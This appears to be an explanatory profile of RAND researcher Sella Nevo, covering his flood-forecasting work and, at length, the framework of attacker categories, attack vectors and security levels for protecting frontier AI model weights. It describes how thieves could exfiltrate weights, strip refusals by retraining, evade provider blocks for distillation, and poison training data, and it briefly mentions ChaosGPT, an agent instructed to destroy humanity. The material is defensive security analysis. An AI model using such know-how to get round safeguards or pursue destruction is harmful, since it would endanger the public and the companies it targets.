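# Sella Nevo on protecting AI model weights from state-level attackers

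## Who is Sella Nevo, and what has he worked on?

Sella Nevo is a researcher in information security and machine learning. He directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) at RAND, a non-profit American research institute that advises governments. He is the lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report that ranks possible thieves of AI models in five categories and defines a matching level of security for each. RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Nevo, credits his work on the subject with setting a standard that many leading AI companies now use, though RAND is his employer. Before RAND, he led the team at Google that built a flood-warning system. Outsiders can check the flood-warning work more easily because it has error rates and a field trial.

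Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They encode its abilities, and anyone with access to them can copy them as a file. To run a language model, a computer loads the weights, turns the user's text into numbers too, and combines the two through a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A company with a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send text and get text back. It can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up those controls by publishing the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Someone who steals the weights can do the same without the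 developer's consent. Nevo pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that whoever holds the weights can also train away the refusals built into the model.

### Flood forecasting at Google

Google began its Flood Forecasting Initiative in 2017 around Patna, the capital of the flood-prone Indian state of Bihar. By September 2020 Nevo, then a senior software engineer, was leading the project, according to Fortune (2020). His unit at Google Research, the Karmel group, also ran several other humanitarian and environmental projects, according to *Sella Nevo*, a biography on the online course site edX. Nevo called the flood system the shared effort of about 30 people.

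Flood forecasting is difficult because data is scarce. Hydrologists normally tune a forecasting model to one river at a time, using long records from a stream gauge, which measures the river's water level. Only a few percent of the world's watersheds have a gauge, and poor countries, where floods do the most harm, publish the least data. The international association of hydrologists made prediction in watersheds without gauges its problem of the decade for 2003–2012 and reported little progress at the end.

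Google's first system avoided this problem by working only on large rivers that had gauges. Nevo, Morin and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework*. Software first cleans the hourly water-level readings, which people in some countries still take by hand, occasionally misplacing a decimal point. A neural network then forecasts the level at each gauge up to 48 hours ahead. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a design for sequences that came before the transformers behind today's chatbots. Its inputs are the past seven days of levels at the gauge, ten days of levels at gauges upstream and seven days of rainfall estimated from satellites. If the forecast passes a warning threshold for that gauge, another program works out which ground will flood. The simpler of its two methods uses satellite radar images of past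 floods to learn, for every 16-metre square, the river level above which that square tends to be under water. The second method adds a detailed elevation map, which lets it estimate depth too. The system then sends alerts to phones in the affected area, through Google Search and Maps, and to the authorities and the Red Cross.

During the 2021 monsoon, the system covered 376 gauges in India and Bangladesh. The flood-prone land around them came to nearly 470,000 square kilometres (the paper's discussion section gives 287,000) and was home to more than 350 million people. About 115 million notifications reached some 22 million people. Google's own models predicted the water level at 167 of the gauges. For the rest, which are included in these totals, the system passed on forecasts from the Indian and Bangladeshi water agencies. At 143 gauges, the alerts did not include a flood map.

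How good were the forecasts? Big rivers rise slowly, so someone who simply predicts that the level will stay where it is will often be nearly right. Nevo and his co-authors therefore scored their models against exactly that prediction:

$$\text{Persistent-NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\text{observed}_i - \text{forecast}_i)^2}{\sum_i (\text{observed}_i - \text{last reading}_i)^2}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than repeating the last reading scores 0. Across the 167 gauges, the LSTM had a median score of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear regression, a method that forecasters in India already used. The LSTM did better at 95% of the gauges, but the linear regression achieved most of the same skill. On a more common measure, which compares the forecast with the river's average level, both models scored above 0.98, and the authors say this is unsurprising for rivers of this kind.

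They scored the flood maps with F1, which combines the share of predicted flooding that happened with the share of real flooding that was predicted. The simple mapping method averaged 75% over 11 test areas, against 70% for a conventional physics simulation that needed far more computation and manual work. In a harder test, they withheld the largest floods from the models and then used them to map the very largest. The median was still 77%, but individual areas ranged from 2% to 97%, so the map for at least one area would have been nearly useless. Nobody had measurements of flood depth to check the depth maps against.

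*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to rivers without gauges, using one model trained on data from 5,680 gauges around the world. *Nature* published the final version in March 2024 as *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*. Nevo is one of its eighteen authors. The preprint already lists his affiliation as RAND, with a note that he did the work while at Google.

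This model doesn't use river levels as input. One LSTM processes the past 365 days of weather over a river's whole drainage area, together with fixed facts about the area such as its terrain, geology and human use. A second LSTM takes the first one's internal state, steps through the seven-day weather forecast, and predicts the flow for each day. Gauge data is used only in training, when the model learns from thousands of rivers how different kinds of land respond to rain and snow. It can then make forecasts for a river that nobody has measured. To test this, the researchers repeatedly held back some of the gauges, trained on the others, and scored the forecasts at the held-back gauges for years that were also left out of training.

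They compared the results with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), the European Union's worldwide forecasting service. Three of the authors work at the centre that operates it. For floods of a size that a river reaches about once in two years, the AI model had the better F1 score at 70% of gauges. For once-in-ten-years floods, it did better at 49%, and many of the remaining gauges were tied. In the best-known result, the AI forecast five days ahead was about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimate. It was significantly better for one-year floods. The tests found no significant difference for two-year and five-year floods, but this does not show that the two are equal. The comparison favoured GloFAS, because its scores included rivers and years that its developers had used for tuning.

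For five-year floods, the AI model's mean F1 score ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the South West Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 to 0.32. These low scores mean that both systems still miss many large floods or raise many false alarms. The improvement matters most where forecasting was poor, and Nearing and colleagues say that forecasts in Africa are now about as good as those Europe had before. Google publishes the forecasts for free for more than 80 countries.

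### Do the warnings help anyone?

Nevo told Rodriguez in 2024 that randomised trials showed the system "significantly reduces injuries and costs from floods", but said most of the results were unpublished. The podcast's page points to a preprint, *Forecasting fate: Experimental evaluation of a flood early warning system*. Jagnani, an economist at Tufts University, lists a trial in Bihar with Rohini Pande of Yale under the same title as the preprint's subtitle. Nevo is not one of the trial's registered investigators, but he presented the project with them in *Evaluating the Impact of a Flood Forecasting Initiative* (Jagnani, Nevo and Pande, 2021).

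Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a comparison of 319 panchayats, local councils that each cover two to five villages, in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*. In 160 of them, chosen at random, trained volunteers pass on Google's alerts by loudspeaker, phone and home visits. The other 159 have no volunteers. Android phones receive the alerts in both groups, so the trial measures what volunteers add to the phone alerts. It has no group of villages without Google's forecasts.

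Volunteers substantially increased the number of flood alerts households received. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025), by the firm that collected the 2023 data, gives early results for two flood seasons. Households in volunteer villages received 2.4 more alerts than other households in 2022, a 294% increase, and 3.5 more in 2023, a 503% increase. These percentages imply that households relying on phones alone averaged less than one alert per season. This fits J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*, which reports that only about one in five respondents used a smartphone in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in the area. In 2023, households in volunteer villages were also 83% more likely to get a warning before the water arrived.

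The effects on health and money are less settled. Households in the volunteer villages spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries. IDinsight calls these decreases of 35.5% and 8.9%, but dividing each amount by its percentage gives the same starting figure of roughly 19,400 rupees, so the percentages look like shares of one combined medical bill. The researchers estimate that in a severe season each dollar spent on the programme saves households between 12 and 36 dollars in medical costs. Economic well-being rose by 0.16 standard deviations among the households with the worst flooding. IDinsight gives no figure for deaths, and the trial's registration, last updated in September 2025, still listed it as ongoing.

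Nevo's summary to Rodriguez is somewhat broader than the evidence. The trial supports the claim that people fare better when somebody brings them Google's warnings in time, which suggests that the warnings are useful. It provides much less evidence about what phone notifications achieve by themselves in villages where few people own a smartphone.

### Effective altruism and teaching

Nevo traces his choice of work to an afternoon when he was 13 and visited a lonely Holocaust survivor through a volunteer programme. He told RAND's interviewer that he realised he had done something that mattered that day, and that he could not say the same of any earlier day. As an adult he became active in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

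He applied that approach to his own project in comments on the movement's online forum, where he writes as sella. Someone had spent about 50 hours investigating floods as a cause for donors and had come away unimpressed. Nevo agreed that he would not make flooding a top priority for the large grant-makers, but he objected to judging the best opportunities in a field by its average. He wrote that estimates put the benefit of early-warning systems at about nine times their cost on average, but at up to hundreds of times in the poor countries that floods hit hardest. He also put the yearly death toll about ten times higher than the investigator had, mainly because the standard disaster database counts immediate deaths and leaves out later deaths from the effects on health. The World Bank has estimated that better warning systems in developing countries would save 23,000 lives a year, a figure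 that Nearing and colleagues repeat in their paper. Nevo thought this might be too high, and that the figure was more plausible as a minimum for the number of people floods kill.

In November 2020, Sella Nevo and Omer Nevo announced Probably Good, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want their work to do good (Nevo and Nevo, 2020, *Introducing Probably Good*). Omer is its chief executive. Both were heavily involved in Effective Altruism Israel at the time, and Sella wrote that Probably Good would probably not have existed without the group, although it was separate and took no money from it. He co-wrote the group's 2020–21 strategy with Gidi Kadosh (Pablo and Kadosh, *Effective Altruism Israel*). He taught applied ethics and information security at Tel Aviv University. His edX biography lists advisory roles at a venture capital firm that invests in climate start-ups and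 at ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters.

### Biosecurity and AI at RAND

Nevo had moved to RAND by July 2023. He directed its Meselson Center, which worked to reduce risks from biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses change competition and threats between countries. On 1 October 2025 RAND merged the two centres into CAST, which initiates much of its own research, using money from donors. RAND's *Staff* page lists Nevo as founding director and principal researcher. Erich Devendorf heads the centre's work on AI security, and Steph Guerra heads its work on AI and biology.

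Nevo's RAND author page, *Sella Nevo*, lists ten publications from 2024 and 2025, seven of which are policy studies on biological risk. Two of those seven, both from 2024, deal with companies that make DNA to order. These companies can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms, but they then have to decide what to do about flagged orders, since the customer may well be a legitimate laboratory. One of the two studies, which Nevo wrote with Tessa Alexanian, covers this follow-up step.

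A 2025 report examines risks in the data used to train biological AI models and what governments could do about them. Another sets out policy options for preventing mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules found in all known life. RAND warns that they might endanger every human, animal and plant on earth. The rest cover the detection of new pandemic pathogens, gaps in the US programme that controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the balance between attack and defence in biology.

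Canary combines the two halves of his work. It is a joint initiative of RAND and METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, and it evaluates the risks of frontier models, with an emphasis on biology. In the July 2026 interview, Nevo said that when the evaluations began three years earlier, the models "couldn't really do much". Now, he said, they can work with cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments on remote instruction, to design and make "a variety of potentially concerning products" with no human involved. He added that the models were getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own, which implies that he thought they could not yet do so. He gave no success rates and named no models, so it is unclear from the interview how close they are. Nevo thought the advances in method were perhaps more important than any single result. Canary had helped to show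 industry and governments how to evaluate openly released models, and had found that tests including AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, reveal abilities that earlier tests had missed.

Nevo named cyberattacks, rather than biology, as the most imminent risk for the coming year, because he expected AI to help attackers before defenders could catch up. He thought that models that could break into an entire business network, even when directed by someone with no skill, might spread within a year. When asked for a recent study he considered especially important, he chose CAST's recommendations to the US government and AI companies on building data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

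## Why does Nevo want weights protected from governments?

Nevo is interested in data centres that could withstand a state partly because of what a thief would gain. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing, text and engineering know-how, and the weights are the product of all of it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a thief would probably save a lot more, because such figures leave out talent and infrastructure.

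Using the finished model is cheap by comparison. Nevo and his co-authors put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Three words make about four tokens, so a million words cost roughly $7. (They convert this to $0.0065 per word, but must mean per thousand words.) Someone who stole GPT-4 and spent $78 million on running it would get more than eleven trillion words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the layout of the calculations that use the weights, but could perhaps work that out from the weights. These estimates date from 2024. Using a stolen model is more expensive if it works for hours on a single task, because it uses far more tokens, and the thief needs enough machines to hold a file that can run to terabytes, but it is still far cheaper than training one.

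A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice, as Kevin Townsend wrote in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* after interviewing Nevo and his co-author Dan Lahav. The company can't recall the copy or keep the copy's refusals working. Nevo's example is Llama, whose weights leaked from Meta in 2023. He said researchers learned from the leak that refusals added by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, don't hold. He doesn't count the leak as a major security event, since Meta was giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish them anyway.

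The safeguards that a company applies through its own interface depend on the weights staying secure. Nevo said that once someone has the weights, many of a lab's other defences "no longer apply" and almost nothing can stop that person from abusing the model. In a talk he gave with Nevo, *The AI Security Landscape* (2025), Lahav put this more strongly, saying "you can't be safe if you're not secure". He also argued that even if a company had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, a thief could undo the work.

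A company can switch off a model for everyone while it holds the only copy, but not after someone steals the weights. Khawam (2026) describes a shutdown from June 2026 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

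Securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from misusing a model through an ordinary account, which Nevo and his co-authors treat as a separate problem. Some defences would also still work after a theft because the AI company never controlled them. For example, DNA companies can still screen their orders, whichever model the customer used. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post on AI and bioweapons, lists much better screening among the policies that could reduce the danger.

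### Competition and catastrophe

Companies have always had a commercial reason to guard their models. Nevo and his co-authors argue that public security is also at stake, so companies must plan for high-priority attacks by states, which discussions of commercial security often leave out. States are much harder to keep out than criminals. Nevo told RAND's interviewer in 2026 that states can spend billions of dollars and combine digital, physical and insider attacks.

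Nevo has two worries about national security. One is strategic competition over which countries will have the most capable models, and so faster economic progress. The other, which he said concerns him most, is that somebody will use a model "to do something terrible". In 2024 his main example was biology, because he thought no other technology could then kill as many people. He named terrorist organisations, rogue states and anarchist hackers among those who might try. He recalled that within a month of GPT-4's launch, someone had used it to build ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It didn't get far, and Nevo wasn't worried about that program itself, but it showed that people would try.

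The two worries call for protection from different thieves. A terrorist group can't mount the operations a leading intelligence service can, so the fear of terrorism justifies strong security but not, by itself, the strongest. Nevo said a company would need the highest of his report's five security levels to be secure against China. The case for that level rests mainly on competition, unless a state that stole the model would use it for mass harm or let its copy spread to people who might.

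Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation overtakes it. Nevo granted that this matters for competition, though he thought theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one. This seems right, but only until the world's defences catch up with what the model can do or an equally capable model is available to everyone for free.

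### Models that anyone can download

The second condition is in doubt, because the best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only some months. Nevo is not on record as opposing open-weight release in general. He and his co-authors gave the subject two sentences in 2024. They wrote that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once its developer has published it, and that the decision whether to publish a future model should be informed by whether its risks justify controlling access to it. His later remarks are consistent with this. In the July 2026 interview he spoke of evaluating openly released models, not of banning them. He also warned about the spread of models that can hack, but did not say whether criminals would get them by theft or by publication.

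A rule of this kind depends on the quality of the risk assessments behind it, and in 2024 the authors called such assessment a nascent field. Few developers of open-weight models still do much of it by the standards of another RAND publication, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four proposed criteria, and most met none.

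Other writers accept a test based on risk but disagree about the baseline. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and colleagues consider marginal risk critical, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models or existing technology. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, which is close to Nevo's position but more elaborate.

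National competition can also be an argument for publishing weights. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries, and that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones. A letter on Microsoft's website (2026) likewise ties American leadership to a strong open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, rather than to any one frontier model. Someone who shares Nevo's first worry could therefore reach a different conclusion about which weights to protect.

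Open models also lower the value of a theft, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available for download. If the stolen model is only months ahead, "years of advantage" seems too high an estimate, at least for China, whose companies make many of the best open models. Nevo raised it only as a possibility, and it may still hold for models that a company uses only internally.

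A theft brings the danger of misuse forward by the length of the gap. A few months could matter a good deal, for instance to people repairing software before criminals get a model that can find the flaws. Nevo expects AI to favour attackers until defenders catch up, so by his reasoning a delay is worthwhile. But weight security can only postpone this kind of harm, unless the developers of open models also hold back the dangerous ones.

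### Copying a model without taking its weights

A rival can also obtain much of what a model can do through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Nevo's 2024 report already covered mimicry of weights as well as theft. In February 2025, he said companies had not acted enough on warnings, and cited as an example OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation.

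In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. In a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), the agencies say that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI development. The companies sent their requests through cloud providers, resellers whose systems obscure the user's identity, and proxies known as "transfer stations", which get round the American companies' regional blocks. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route,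 the companies' software switched to another.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and R1 had been public since January. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this, but both models still came out after mid-2025. The list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had itself published with open weights. These errors make the individual entries less reliable but don't weaken the general charge much.

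Better protection of the weights would not have prevented any of this, because the companies took only the models' outputs. The agencies therefore focus on the interface, recommending that American companies look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with cloud platforms and resellers.

A distilled model is still less valuable than a stolen one. The distiller needs a capable model of its own to train, has to pay for the answers, and gets only those that the original's safeguards let through. The abilities that the agencies list are mostly commercial, such as coding, mathematics, legal work and customer service. Distillation therefore mainly weakens the argument that secure weights can preserve a national lead. It gives less direct access to the dangerous knowledge that companies train their models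 to withhold. Even so, a model can become more dangerous as its general abilities improve, and the six companies have published the weights of many of their models.

### Are weights the right thing to guard?

Rodriguez told Nevo that she would have expected the code or the most powerful algorithms to matter more. He agreed that these need protection too, along with the training data and the interface, but said his team had started with weights because they combine all the costly ingredients. RAND's 2024 report adds that weights are easier to guard. The file is so large that a company has a better chance of noticing or preventing a copy, and most people who use a model don't need to read the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the company never had exclusive control of it.

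In July 2026 Nevo and five colleagues took up the harder problem of securing algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. From 2012 to 2023, such advances halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

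A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but a stolen insight is worth little to someone without the means to apply it. A rival with chips, data and engineers could use the insight in every model it built from then on, so the authors consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. This fits Nevo's two worries fairly well, since a terrorist group would want the weights, while a state with its own data centres might prefer the insights. As an exception, the authors note that some techniques for improving a finished model are so cheap that a small group could apply them to one it had downloaded.

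Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal an insight, 38 of which they carry over from the work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve people: coaxing details out of an employee, recruiting or exploiting a former one, looking over someone's shoulder, and surveillance from inside or outside the building. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with training data so that a model later leaks insights.

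Since a company can't keep ideas on one locked server, the authors organise their defences around compartmentalisation, which means dividing up secrets so that no one person or system holds them all. They define five levels of insight security, matched to the same five categories of attacker as the levels for weights:

| Level | How the company divides its secrets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security measures, with no compartments yet |
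| 2 | Teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people |
| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee reaches only one |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments, and all work on insights happens at approved sites |

The fifth level also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The authors acknowledge that these measures would be particularly hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. They consulted 20 experts, nearly all from security; only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The group largely agreed on the first two levels and on the danger from insiders. They disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth the lost productivity, and a panel with more AI researchers might have disagreed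 more.

The authors take no position on which insights a company should keep secret, and they say it is contested whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. They also don't expect every company to protect insights as heavily as weights. They suggest that a company that thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights might reasonably aim for level four for its weights and stay at level two for its insights.

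## How do the five attacker categories and five security levels work?

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published the levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), two years before the levels for insights. They sorted attackers by resources, estimated which attacks each kind could carry out, and then listed the defences a company would need. They wanted AI companies and governments to have a common scale, because without one, two companies can both promise to keep out criminals but install very different defences.

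Five of the six authors worked at RAND. The sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, and is its chief executive according to the company's own summary of the work, *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND had published an interim report by Nevo, Lahav and three others in 2023. For the final version, the team interviewed 32 experts according to the methods chapter, or 31 according to the conclusion. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies and four more used to. Six were government security specialists, six came from the wider security industry, and two specialised in insider threats, meaning people with legitimate access who steal or help a thief. The team also reviewed research papers, government documents and press reports, mainly to find real cases of each attack.

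### Five kinds of attacker

The authors call their attacker categories operational capacity, or OC. The people, times and budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
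| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, including experts in human spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
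| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories describe operations, so the same group can appear in more than one. A capable gang that tries the same attack on thousands of companies at once is running an OC2 operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations.

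A single scale works less well for insiders. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has a badge and a login. Nevo said in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris that his team grouped the two because a company should expect either to get past its first line of defence, and because stopping either costs a similar amount. The third security level therefore includes the measures against both.

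### Scoring 38 ways to steal a model

An attack vector is one distinct way of advancing towards the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38, in nine groups:

- running malicious code
- stealing or guessing logins
- breaking the system that checks logins
- finding a way round that system
- attacks specific to AI
- eavesdropping and other indirect routes to data
- physical access
- compromised suppliers
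- recruiting, coercing or planting people

The team listed most of the vectors because it found a real case of each. For a few that only states use, several experts vouched for cases that aren't public. Some of the AI-specific vectors are included because most of the experts who commented thought them likely.

The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, worked by compromising a software supplier. The attackers, thought to be a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid a back door in SolarWinds' software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and the attackers chose more than 200 of them to break into further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo said that the attackers controlled each of these intrusions manually and had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

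Other cases involved much less technology. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, thieves posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, passed information about chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union. Better software would not have stopped him. Nevo and his coauthors warn that spending heavily on defenses against one group of attacks doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another.

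The experts then estimated how likely a single operation in each category was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. They assumed the target was an average technology company with only widely available security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if taking them requires further steps. The experts also considered whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk, which is partly why a military takeover scores only 2 even for OC5.

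These scores are rough. The team collected initial estimates, asked the experts to correct draft scores, then held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The final numbers are the team's judgement of the experts' central view, after rejecting claims that known cases contradicted. The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about states, whose operations seldom become public.

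The threat grows with each attacker category. Amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors, OC2 attackers on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all 38. OC5 attackers also get the top score on 20 vectors. Nine vectors score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, although the authors write "eight" in their chapters and "about a dozen" in their summary.

*Securing AI Model Weights* puts each defence in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack vector it guards against. Side-channel attacks, for example, extract secrets from the physical traces of a computer's work, such as its power use, heat or sound. In one of Nevo's examples, malware on a phone lying on a desk identifies a password from the sound of someone typing it on a work computer. These attacks score 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, so the defences begin at level four. At that level, machines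 holding the weights can't share a room with untrusted devices or stand where someone could see them through a window, and staff must leave phones and laptops elsewhere. Level five adds random noise and delays to outside connections, and requires the model's calculations to take the same time whatever the values of its weights.

The cut-off is fairly lenient, because a score of 1 can still mean a 20% chance of success. If ten independent operations each had a 10% chance of success with some vector, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. Nevo and his coauthors point out that repeated attempts raise the odds. They also adjusted the levels over several rounds of discussion with the experts, rather than applying the rule mechanically.

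### What each level requires

Each security level (SL) includes all the measures of the levels below it. Nevo counted 167 recommended measures, and the table lists only some of the main ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs for the weights, multifactor login, prompt software updates, standard security products | None specified |
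| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, physical security keys for login, tracking of copies, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | OC3 | No direct reading of the weights, a few central storage sites, background checks and an insider threat programme, elite outside testers | Two |
| SL4 | OC4 | Weights on physically separate systems, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a security team of about 100 | Four |
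| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamperproof hardware, armed guards, no one alone with the system, protection equal to that for top-secret material | Eight |

*Securing AI Model Weights* offers these as benchmarks rather than as a standard, and a company could reach the same protection by somewhat different means. The paper makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations it is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 the paper described SL5 as out of reach for the time being, and people still dispute whether a working AI company could achieve it.

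An independent security layer is one that should hold even if every other layer has failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one breaks, the company has to treat the whole system as having failed. Companies need this much redundancy because attackers may have zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor and the security community don't yet know about or haven't yet fixed. A couple of layers may be enough against a criminal group with one or two zero-days, but a state may have dozens. China, for example, requires researchers to report the flaws they find to the government, which Nevo said passes them to its hackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* gives no calculation for the numbers two, four and eight, so they are best read as a rough indication of how much more redundancy each step needs.

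For people who work on the models, the biggest change probably comes at SL3, where even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. The authors suggest three ways for them to keep working:

- Staff send requests through software that the security team has checked, much as customers do when they use a chatbot.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server that limits how much data can come out.
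- Staff work freely with the weights in a sealed room on an isolated network, and carry no data out.

The second option depends on the size of the file. One suggested limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy. A thief might not need the full file, since a model still works reasonably well with its weights stored at lower precision, and part of a model may also be dangerous. The advice is therefore to plan as though the file were at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, copying it would still take more than 28 years.

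Another of their examples is much looser. They suggest a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 people on the list. One researcher could then extract 12 gigabytes a year, which is more than the 1% of the weights they propose as the yearly limit for everyone combined. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 gigabytes a year. The principle is sound, but a company that copied these numbers without checking them would get much less protection than it expected.

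### What to do first

The authors generally recommend finishing one level before spending heavily on the next. Their list of urgent priorities nevertheless draws on several levels:

- Write a security plan that covers every route to the weights.
- Move all copies onto a small number of monitored systems.
- Reduce the number of people with access.
- Harden the interfaces that the remaining people use.
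- Set up an insider threat programme.
- Build several layers of defence.
- Hire outside experts to attack the system.
- Adopt confidential computing.

In 2024, they thought companies could do most of this within about a year. They also urged companies to start early on measures that might take five years, such as isolated networks for training and special hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights.

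Nevo particularly emphasised testing by outside red teams, who try to break into the system, because nobody can prove from first principles that a system is secure. No company can pay for a simulated attack as large as a real OC5 operation, so he suggested giving the testers advantages. These could include stolen credentials, a description of the defences, and a few cards that each let them declare one obstacle beaten, as if they had a zero-day for it. The company grants these advantages because a state might have them, so if the testers reach the weights, it can't object that a real attacker would have lacked them. He also wanted part of the testers' pay to depend on success.

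Irregular sells this kind of testing to AI companies, so Lahav stands to gain from the recommendation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda for the field that Nevo and Lahav co-wrote, discloses the same conflict of interest for several of its proposals.

### How many people can a company trust?

Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies he thought took security most seriously. To show why this worried him, he asked listeners to imagine the head of an AI company who gives 50 employees full access and is 98% confident in each of them. The chance that none of the 50 steals the weights is

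$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364$$

If each of 50 employees has a 98% chance of not stealing the weights, the chance that none of them does is about 36% (Nevo said 37%), which leaves a 64% chance of at least one theft. He doubted that any chief executive knew 50 people well enough to be 98% sure of each of them, given that the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and someone might bribe, blackmail or persuade an employee.

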